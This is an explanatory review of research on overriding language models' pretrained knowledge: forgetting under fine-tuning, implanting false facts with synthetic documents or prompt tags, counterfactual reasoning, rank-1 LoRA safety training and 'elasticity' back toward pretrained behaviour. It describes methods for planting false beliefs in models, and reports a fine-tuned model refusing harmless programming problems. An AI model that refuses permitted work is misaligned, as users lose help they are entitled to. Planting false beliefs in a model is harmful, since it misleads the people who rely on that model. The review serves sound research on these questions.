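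Entropy weighting mostly prevents the model from learning overrides, rather than reducing the damage that learning them does to its other knowledge. In Diao and colleagues' training curves, the error on low-entropy tokens stayed roughly constant instead of falling towards zero. They acknowledge that the method is unsuitable for teaching a model that the sky is green or for correcting an outdated fact, since it would suppress the change the developer wants.

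### How large the push from a conflict is

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the gradient, the set of weight adjustments that would reduce the error fastest. They argue that when training data contradicts a confident prediction of the model's, the gradient is very large, and the resulting weight changes overwrite other things the model has learned.

This is easy to check at the model's output. With the usual training loss, the gradient with respect to the token scores, or logits, is

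gradient = predicted probabilities − target

where the target is 1 for the token in the training data and 0 for every other token. Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.01 and "Paris" 0.98, and training demands "Rome". The gradient is −0.99 for "Rome" and 0.98 for "Paris", and the remaining tokens add almost nothing. Its length is

√(0.99² + 0.98²) ≈ 1.39

If the model instead guesses evenly among 20 cities, the gradient is −0.95 for the correct one and 0.05 for each of the other 19:

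√(0.95² + 19 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.97

The confident conflict produces a moderately longer gradient than uncertainty does, about 1.4 times as long. Only a small part of that difference comes from the lower starting probability of the right answer. If "Rome" again had a probability of 0.01 but 99 other tokens had 0.01 each, the length would be 0.99. No distribution can give a length above √2, or about 1.41.

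The push may also have to continue for longer. Raising the probability of "Rome" from 0.01 to 0.99 takes a log-odds shift of 9.2, while starting from 0.05, an even guess among 20 candidates, takes 7.5, so this adds another factor of 1.2. Neither factor looks large enough to explain why one kind of token would cause nearly all the forgetting.

The gradient with respect to the weights could still differ more, because it also depends on how strongly each weight affects the scores. Diao and colleagues found strong gradients on confident conflicts in their training data, but they note that low-probability tokens generally produce the strongest gradients. Their optimiser, AdamW, divides each weight's update by a measure of its recent gradient size, so doubling a gradient doesn't necessarily double the weight change.

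The direction of the gradient may matter more than its size. In the example with 20 cities, training lowers 19 scores slightly, whereas in the conflict almost all of the decrease falls on "Paris". Since "Paris" is the right answer to many other questions, a weight change that makes it less likely here could make it less likely there too. This would explain why conflicts do special harm without an especially large gradient, but the masking experiment does not test this explanation.

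Masking may also reduce forgetting simply because it removes tokens that produce large gradients, so the model's weights change less. A proper control would mask other tokens, or lower the learning rate, until the overall weight change was the same, but Diao and colleagues report neither.

Their other results do give some evidence that the choice of tokens matters. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), an existing method they used for comparison, reduces the weight of every low-probability token, whether or not the model is confident in a different one. DFT helped preserve Qwen3-4B's general ability, but the other two models forgot more with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, even though they improved less at mathematics. This suggests that smaller gradients on improbable tokens are not enough to protect general ability. The entropy-weighted version of Qwen2.5-32B gained nearly as much in mathematics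 as the ordinary one and lost about a third as much general ability, so its reduced forgetting was not simply a result of learning less.

### Facts the model lacks

Earlier work suggests that fine-tuning can also do damage when the new facts are merely unknown to the model, rather than contradicting what it knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about people, places and works. Before that, they asked the model each question with 10 different prompts, and for each prompt they took its most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and as highly known if the most probable answer was right with all 10 prompts.

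The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown facts and stopped when its performance on separate questions peaked, it answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly. After 50 epochs, it had learned all its training examples, but its accuracy on the highly known test questions had fallen to 55.8%. A model trained for just as long on highly known facts scored 98.4%, so long training alone did not cause the drop. Gekhman and colleagues call the new errors hallucinations because the model gave false answers to questions it could previously answer.

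They also fitted a straight-line formula to the results of many training runs:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share − 8.3 × unknown share

Accuracy is the percentage of all test questions answered correctly, including those about unknown facts. The two shares are the proportions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts the model has learned so far. If half of the training examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

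Some of these unknown facts may have contradicted an answer the model already favored. A model that never gives the right answer may have no settled answer, or it may give the same wrong one every time. When asked "Where is Benedict located?", the model gave answers that included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which suggests it was guessing. The right answer was Hubbard County. If the model had always answered Texas, the example would still have counted as unknown, but learning the right answer would have meant overriding a confident prediction.

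Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the basic experiment with newer open models. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it already knew before this training. Accuracy peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the model was trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, 18 points higher. The gap was smaller for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at 11 or 12 points.

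### Overlap with stored facts

A shortage of capacity would explain why larger models lose less. To test that explanation, Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B up to a million invented facts about which country a place was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4.

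The damage also rose with the similarity between the invented names and real cities. The researchers replaced one or two tokens of the invented names with pieces of random identifiers, then measured the cosine similarity between the original model's internal states for each set of names and its states for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after 10,000 facts |
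|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

If the damage came from a simple capacity limit, the number of facts would matter more than the names in them. But learning a million facts is a weaker test of this limit than it sounds. Choosing among some 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits, and an eight-character identifier takes 32 more. At 2 bits per parameter, a million such facts need about 20 million parameters, or 1.3% of the model. If the model had that much spare capacity, it could store them without losing other knowledge. The test questions also concerned real places, so they would have missed damage to anything that resembles a random identifier, such as parts of computer code.

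Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the network as a memory that links a vector for each subject, called its key, to an answer. Because the keys overlap, a change made for one subject also affects others:

change in an answer's score for an old subject = learning rate × answer term × key overlap

The answer term depends on which answer the training favours and which it suppresses. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to how similar the two keys are. With enough such facts, "Greece" or another wrong answer can overtake "Italy". This fits an earlier finding, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. If the memory account is right, models with more dimensions should also suffer less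 interference, so the advantage of larger models doesn't show whether limited capacity or overlap causes the damage. Weakly held facts should also be lost first. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had answered inconsistently, compared with 13 on well-known ones.

In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues addressed the question of update size that masking left open, although they used unknown facts. They compared two ways of restraining training on 10,000 name-like places. One penalised movement of the weights away from an earlier version of the model. The other, self-distillation, penalised changes in the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. They set the strength of the weight penalty so that its gradients were as large as those from self-distillation. The weight penalty still left about 10 points of forgetting, roughly the same as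 ordinary fine-tuning, while self-distillation removed most of it. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on which changes training makes to the weights than on the total size of those changes.

The memory account predicts surprisingly mild damage from contradictions. Teaching a model that the capital of France is Rome changes the answer for an existing key, but that key overlaps with the keys for Spain and Italy no more than the key for a convincing invented country might. In the example above, the contradiction needs a push about 1.4 times stronger and 1.2 times longer. Suppose the interference follows a normal distribution and each old fact has a single rival answer. If new facts cause a model to forget 7% of its old ones, doubling the interference would raise that to about 23%. Clemente and colleagues found that 1,000 contradictions made GPT-2 small forget 82% of its old facts. Either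 the contradictions must have had an effect that this account leaves out, such as teaching a general habit of changing answers, or the training must have disturbed the small model in some other way.

Self-distillation might allow developers to install an override with less damage. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, it reduced the loss on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues did not test contradictions, where the penalty would pull the answer back towards "Paris", so developers would probably have to apply it only to questions that the override does not contradict.

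## Whether models can reason with facts that contradict their pretraining

The fine-tuning experiments counted a new fact as learned once the model gave the new answer to a familiar question. A model could pass that test by saying Rome is the capital of France and still plan a walk through the French capital along the Seine. Ordinary facts affect many answers that don't mention them, but a fact that contradicts pretraining might not.

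A model might repeat a new fact without reasoning from it for several reasons. The old fact may still compete with the new one at inference time and make the model perform worse. Training may have stored the new fact shallowly, as a reply to one kind of question. The model may also treat the fact as a claim from an unreliable source, or as part of a role it is playing. It matters which explanation is right, because better training data might fix shallow storage, or lead the model to treat the fact as reliable, without hurting performance on other tasks.

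### Implanting a fact with documents

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take a false fact for granted. Developers then train another model to predict the text of these documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. The description settles questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year would keep its length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. A model then used the description to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture.

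The researchers compared the method with two that take less compute. The first was a system prompt, which is text the model reads before the user's first message. A model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, a targeted weight edit like ROME and MEMIT, often called mechanistic editing.

The researchers tested how widely a model used an implanted fact by setting tasks that depended on it indirectly. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false fact or the true one. Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the false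 facts, while mechanistically edited models mostly failed to. The document-trained models also gave answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean that relied on the false facts, although all the documents were in English.

Under pressure, the prompted models often abandoned the false fact, while the document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes argued back. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text containing the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. More reasoning made little difference to a document-trained Qwen3-32B, which kept to its implanted facts with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning and changed position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

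The researchers also used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for facts supplied in the prompt, even though models readily abandoned those when challenged. Such a probe may therefore detect what a model currently treats as true rather than what it will still treat as true when challenged.

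In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained the probe on examples that included implanted facts. The results depended on how plausible the false facts were.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed all of them |
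| Earlier event, conceivable but false | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected |

Detection by the probe is weak evidence of disbelief, because the documents differed from ordinary text in other ways. For example, they used words such as "surprising" far more often than web pages do, and the probe may have relied partly on that.

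Some results with synthetic documents are weaker. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions but not its behaviour in practical tasks. These topics involve attitudes more than single facts, which may explain the weaker result. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that an implanted belief may be role-play or may hold only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. When they told a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that a fact was true, it did well on direct questions but, unlike the document-trained models, did badly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning.

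Models can also bring up an implanted fact when it isn't relevant. After training on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model mentioned the drug when asked for advice on a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this, as did starting each document with a fixed marker that the model did not have to predict. The trained models still brought up their implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

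### How much the strength of the prior matters

Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model gave each false answer in a multiple-choice question, and used it to predict how well training would implant the false fact. It explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their tests. Training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, was enough to implant the more plausible facts, while the implanting of egregious ones kept improving beyond that. With the number of training steps fixed, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief in one egregious fact from 80% to 50% but didn't affect the more plausible facts.

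This is a lot of text for one false fact. Storing the answer takes almost no capacity, and even a full description of a false world is only a few paragraphs long. The documents seem to be needed mainly to connect the fact to everything else it affects.

Slocum and colleagues also implanted six false facts in models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models used them about as often as smaller ones when answering open questions, and more often in two harder tests. Small models' limited capacity could explain the difference, but the researchers prefer the explanation that larger models tend to learn more from the same fine-tuning data.

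A model trained on the false inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The model had evidently kept both the old fact and its replacement, and which one it used depended on the question.

### Reasoning from a false premise in the prompt

Sometimes a model has to combine a counterfactual premise with facts it learned in pretraining. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) studied questions such as which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still remember that the tower is in Paris.

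GPT-4o and GPT-5, two OpenAI models, first answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, where guessing would score 50%. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, accuracy was between 90% and 100%. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was close to 50%. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its accuracy on new information to about 90% but barely improved its accuracy on contradictory premises.

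Some of these failures may be due to unclear questions. In one example, the model had to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand and then decide whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The intended answer was yes, but a model could reasonably answer no, because nothing in the premise cancels the other effects of heavy rain, and one version of the prompt invited the model to go beyond the given information.

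A second experiment avoided this problem, because the right answers followed from a fixed set of rules. Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a random network of invented entities and relations, until the models could combine two facts that they had not seen together. They then fine-tuned the models on three kinds of question with a false premise:

- The premise changes the first step, as in "If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there?"
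- The premise changes the second step, as in the question about the Eiffel Tower and Italy.
- The premise is irrelevant, as when New York is in Canada and the question is about the Eiffel Tower.

The models quickly learned to repeat the entity named in the premise, but they did not learn to decide when the premise mattered. Repeating the entity always works when the premise changes the second step, because the premise then names the answer. It fails when the premise is irrelevant. Questions with irrelevant premises made up a third of the training data, but the models never did well on them.

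Yamin and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had destroyed the stored facts by fine-tuning the same pretrained models on a control task. The models answered ordinary two-step questions, with no false premise, by writing out the intermediate entity. They reached 100% accuracy on new questions, so fine-tuning on a new task does not by itself make the facts unusable.

The control task was easier in one respect, because the models could write down the intermediate entity and so needed fewer layers. The questions with a false premise required a direct answer. On this evidence alone, the models might have had too few layers to handle the premise and both steps.

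Yamin and colleagues also mixed the false-premise questions into pretraining, and accuracy approached 100% even on the type of question where the model had done worst. Marking these questions with a special token made learning faster. The network therefore had enough layers and parameters for the task, and the difficulty came from learning the task after it had learned the facts. Training order held back Harwani and Zheng's narrow image classifiers in a similar way. Yamin and colleagues' pretraining made many passes through the data, though, so the extra practice may have helped as much as the timing. They add that such pretraining can harm performance on factual questions, but they give no figures.

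The small models relied too much on the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 seemed to rely too much on facts learned in training. Yamin and colleagues suggest the GPT models did so because developers train commercial models to be factually accurate. If so, part of their resistance to false premises comes from post-training rather than pretraining.

### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

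In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combined prompting with document training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, and put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They wanted the model to treat any fact in the tag as true, including facts it had never seen in training.

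An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%, a further gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in facts. On new facts from two public datasets, the rate was lower, rising from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

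This measure is stricter than needed to judge whether a model can use a fact. A model that reasons correctly from Rome to the Tiber but adds that it got Rome from the prompt would count as a failure. After training, about 90% of answers from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the false fact, but no more than 20% did so without citing the prompt.

For most kinds of fact, the tag-trained Qwen3-8B drew indirect conclusions and made rough estimates from a false fact nearly as often as models trained on documents about that fact alone. It was less reliable when users objected. After two objections, the original model still held to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the tag-trained model in 47%. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, raised this to 55%. Models trained on a single fact held to it even more often.

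Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model registered a fact as false. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an intermediate state makes more likely in the output, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "wrong" or "mistaken". The figures below are averages over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36, measured just after the model read the fact.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
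|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |
| Tag-trained | False | 0.013 |

The original model showed clear signs of the conflict, and training removed nearly all of them for facts in the tag. Part of the drop may reflect a general weakening of the signal, because the tag-trained model also produced fewer falsity words for false statements outside the tag. The tag-trained model was no more likely to abandon facts with higher readings after objections, although this link did appear after reinforcement learning.

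### Competition, shallow storage and distrust

One of Slocum and colleagues' experiments separates the effect of shallow storage from that of the model's prior. They kept the fact and the number of documents the same but varied how many different instructions they used to generate the documents. At one extreme, all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the same description. That model answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it did much worse on indirect consequences. Both models had to overcome the same prior, so the difference must have come from how training stored the fact. Mechanistic editing probably has the same problem, since it changes the answers to particular sentences. It also worked badly with the long, complicated sentences that the false worlds required.

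New facts are not necessarily stored shallowly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* found that, without writing out their reasoning, models could not combine two invented facts but did clearly better than chance when one fact was invented and the other came from pretraining. A model fine-tuned to believe that Rome is the capital of France needs the second kind of combination to infer that the Tiber runs through the French capital, because it already knew Rome's river. If it fails to make that inference, the newness of the fact is a poor explanation.

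Distrust of the source seems to matter little during document training. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in their documents with well-known ones, invented ones or none at all, and the results barely changed. They also labeled each document as synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, which weakened belief only in egregious facts. Distrust may therefore add to the effect of a strong prior without having much effect on its own. An instruction to pretend had a much larger effect. A model trained on conversations in which it had to pretend that a fact was true no longer acted on the fact once the researchers removed the instruction.

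When facts are given in a prompt, distrust probably matters more than competition from old facts. Events from after a model's training data ends don't contradict anything it has learned, so no old fact competes with them. Sutradhar and Roger's tag-trained models still did worse with these events than models trained on documents about them, because the tag-trained models tended to attribute the information to the prompt.

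Competition from the old fact best explains why models have trouble with egregious falsehoods. The more confident the original model was in the old fact, the harder the falsehood was to implant, and a model could use the inverse cube law in one setting while rejecting it in another. But this competition does not seem to persist after every override. Document-trained models kept to plausible falsehoods through long reasoning, and the Jacobian lens showed almost no trace of conflict once training had covered a fact.

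The training also left general ability largely intact. Sutradhar and Roger's models scored within the margin of error of the original on tests of academic knowledge, science and mathematics. As a side effect, however, models trained on a single false fact assigned invented names, such as a mineral called "orrenite", an average probability of 34% of being real, compared with 1% for the original model and 12% for the tag-trained one.

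These benchmark scores measure damage from training, since the questions did not call for the false facts. It is harder to judge from either study whether using a false fact at inference time makes a model's answers worse, because the judges recorded whether an answer fitted the false facts or the true ones, not how good it was. A bakery budget based on 450°F ovens could contain bad arithmetic and still count as a success. Sutradhar and Roger's collection pairs every false fact with a true one, so researchers could give a model equally hard calculations based on each and compare its accuracy.

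## How large a weight change an override needs

Implanting a single false fact can take thousands of documents, but the change this makes to the weights may still be small. Researchers can find out how small with LoRA, where they fix the size of the change before training by choosing its *rank*. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 1, LoRA's two thin matrices are one column and one row of 4,096 numbers each, so training sets only 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as in the original matrix. Each additional rank adds another 8,192.

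Rank also limits what the change can do. If the vector x enters the matrix, a rank-1 addition changes the output by

(a · x) × b

where a is the row and b is the column. The product a · x is a single number that measures how far x points in the direction of a. The addition therefore responds to one property of its input and always writes the same vector, in a larger or smaller amount. It resembles a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

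### Training refusals at rank 1

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether changes this small can make reasoning models refuse harmful requests. They used three open models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training data paired harmful requests with refusals, each preceded by the thought "I should not answer this question!" They measured safety on harmful requests from StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, with another model judging the answers. They measured reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

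Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but lowered their reasoning scores, a loss known as the safety tax. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the originals. The 14B model did slightly worse at programming and the 8B model did slightly worse on AIME, while the 7B model improved across the tests.

Higher ranks brought no clear benefit. In the 14B model, rank 1 gave the best combination of safety and accuracy on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. The researchers also changed only one matrix per layer, the up-projection, which carries information from the residual stream to the layer's neurons. This worked about as well as changing all three matrices in that part of the layer, and better on programming. They then changed the up-projection in only 16 of the model's 48 layers. Changing layers 17 to 32 worked as well as changing all 48 on AIME and GPQA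 and slightly worse on programming, while changing layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 gave clearly worse results.

The matrices in this model are larger than 4,096 by 4,096, but even if each rank-1 change takes 20,000 numbers, sixteen of them total only 320,000, or about 0.002% of the model. At 2 bits per parameter, they could store about 80 kilobytes.

Full fine-tuning changed the weights in far more directions than it needed to. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the *stable rank* of the weight changes, which is roughly the number of directions that share the change. If one direction dominates, the stable rank is near 1. In most layers of the 14B model, it was between about 40 and 100. They suggest that the unnecessary directions interfere with weights the model needs for reasoning.

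But some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals rather than damaged reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned model often refused programming problems unless the tester started the answer for it. Refusing a harmless problem counts as a wrong answer, even if the model could solve it. They also used one learning rate for all their experiments, so full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might have done less harm.

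### Why a limit on rank could protect other abilities

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also analysed a simple linear model that learns an original task and then a new one. The new task's data contain slight noise in the directions that the original task uses. This noise is unrelated to the right answers, so full fine-tuning reduces its error by setting the weights for those directions to zero, which erases the original task. The harm therefore comes from removing weights that the new task doesn't need, rather than from storing the new task.

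A low-rank change has to spend its few directions where they reduce the error most, which is on the new task itself. If the rank is higher than the new task needs, training uses the excess to erase parts of the original one. Leaving out a small term, the theory gives

loss on the original task ≤ C × Δ / D

where C is the loss of a model that outputs zero for everything, Δ is the excess rank, and D is the stable rank of the original task. With an excess of 1, the loss is at most 0.8% of C if D is 118.5, 6% if D is 15.5, and 83% if D is 1.2. Abilities that use many directions should therefore survive a poorly chosen rank better than simple ones.

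The theory assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular directions, so it leaves out the overlap between stored facts that seemed to cause most of the forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments with invented places. It also assumes that training reaches the best possible solution for the new task, but developers usually stop much earlier.

As a check, the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. This time LoRA did not balance safety and other abilities well. The researchers suggest following instructions has a lower D than reasoning, but they did not measure D for either. The model was also less than a quarter the size of the smallest reasoning model, so a lack of capacity would explain the result equally well.

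### What a small update leaves open

The rank-1 result is good evidence that refusals need little storage, but it may be weaker evidence about other overrides. A language model has read many refusals and many descriptions of harmful acts, so it probably has most of what it needs already, and training may only have to connect recognizing a harmful request to refusing it. The model has no similar background for an invented fact.

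The number of weights that change also doesn't determine how much the change disturbs the network while it runs. A rank-1 addition can write a very long vector into the residual stream, which could overwhelm everything else there. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's reasoning tests would not detect this if it happened only during refusals, because the tests contained no requests to refuse. They measured A_off, not A_on. To measure A_on, an experimenter could combine a harmful request with a separate mathematics problem, ask the model to respond to both, and score only the mathematics.

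One of their smaller experiments bears on interference between weights. They took a rank-4 addition and removed the parts that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of each original matrix. Safety fell, and they had to enlarge what remained to restore it, so the refusals had partly relied on directions the model already used heavily. But removing the overlap improved the balance between safety and reasoning only modestly, and not on every test, so sharing those directions had evidently done little harm.

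### Change in output as a predictor of forgetting

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much a model forgets, as Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with weight penalties suggested. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a better guide after comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left the other scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so such a penalty cannot explain the difference.

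Comparing possible predictors required many complete training runs, so the researchers built a much smaller experiment. They pretrained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, so any even digit was a correct answer for a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

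The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a curve fitted to each measure accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀ ‖ π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π ‖ π₀) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between distributions | 0.80 |
| Size of weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

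The R² of 0.96 is for this small network. For the language models, the same kind of curve gave an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute partly to noisier measurements. The rank of the weight change did not help predict forgetting, because both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning changed the weights at full rank. A low-rank change may therefore be one way to avoid forgetting, but it isn't necessary.

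The best predictor, KL(π₀ ‖ π), reverses the order of the two models in the KL formula given earlier, so it averages over what the original model would have written. It grows when training suppresses outputs that the original model favoured. By this measure, raising a behaviour's probability from 0.001 to 0.99 gives a KL of 4.6 nats, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.99 gives 2.6. The rarer behaviour still requires a larger change, but only 1.8 times as large instead of six.

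In one version of the digit experiment, supervised fine-tuning taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit. If the network had originally divided its probability equally among the five even answers, putting 99% of it on 0 would produce a KL divergence of 3.2 nats without making its answers any more correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded all five answers, so the network could keep its original probabilities. Much of the extra forgetting under supervised fine-tuning therefore came from overriding defaults that the task did not require the network to change.

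The researchers also calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the fitted curve, because they changed the labels deliberately and kept the training method the same.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger KL on the new task harms old abilities. They mention interference between representations and implicit limits on capacity as possible explanations. A capacity limit looks less likely because in their tests, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off between learning chemistry and keeping other abilities, whereas a shortage of capacity should have hurt the smallest most. However, they tested this on only one task and one family of models.

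*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the advantage of reinforcement learning on four Llama and Qwen models but found that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering the average on other tasks.

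One comparison by Chen and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a simple KL rule. They fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers to the training questions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, filtering a model's answers in this way gives the one closest to the original, measured by KL(π ‖ π₀). Under the KL rule, the models should have forgotten little, but they forgot a great deal. Repeated training on a fixed set of answers may have moved them well beyond the distribution the answers came from. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each epoch, it reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting.

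Neither study shows that developers can install a true override with so small a change. By the earlier calculation, making a rare behaviour nearly certain takes a large KL divergence whatever the training method. Reinforcement learning may not install the behaviour at all, as happened with the hidden codes in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

### Whether models drift back to their pretrained behaviour

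An override might also be hard to keep. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that aligned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when trained further, a property they call elasticity. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. If the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, a little further training should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

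The theory assumes that the model fits all the data together, so larger datasets have more influence. But developers train on one dataset after another, and the most recent one can influence the model out of proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is a different assumption, about how the data are distributed.

The first experiment fine-tuned three Llama models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. It then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the training error was lower when later checkpoints were trained on earlier answers, by between 0.1% and 30%. However, the two directions used different answers, and the error may have been lower because earlier checkpoints write more predictable text. None of the saved checkpoints was the pretrained model, so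 the result shows at most that it is easier to return to a recent state.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

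This shows that the behaviour is easy to reverse, but it is less clear that models are pulled back towards their pretrained behaviour. A pretrained model writes both positive and negative reviews, so training it to write only negative ones doesn't restore its default. Larger models may also have lost the behaviour faster because they learn more from the same number of examples, as Slocum and colleagues suggest for implanted facts.

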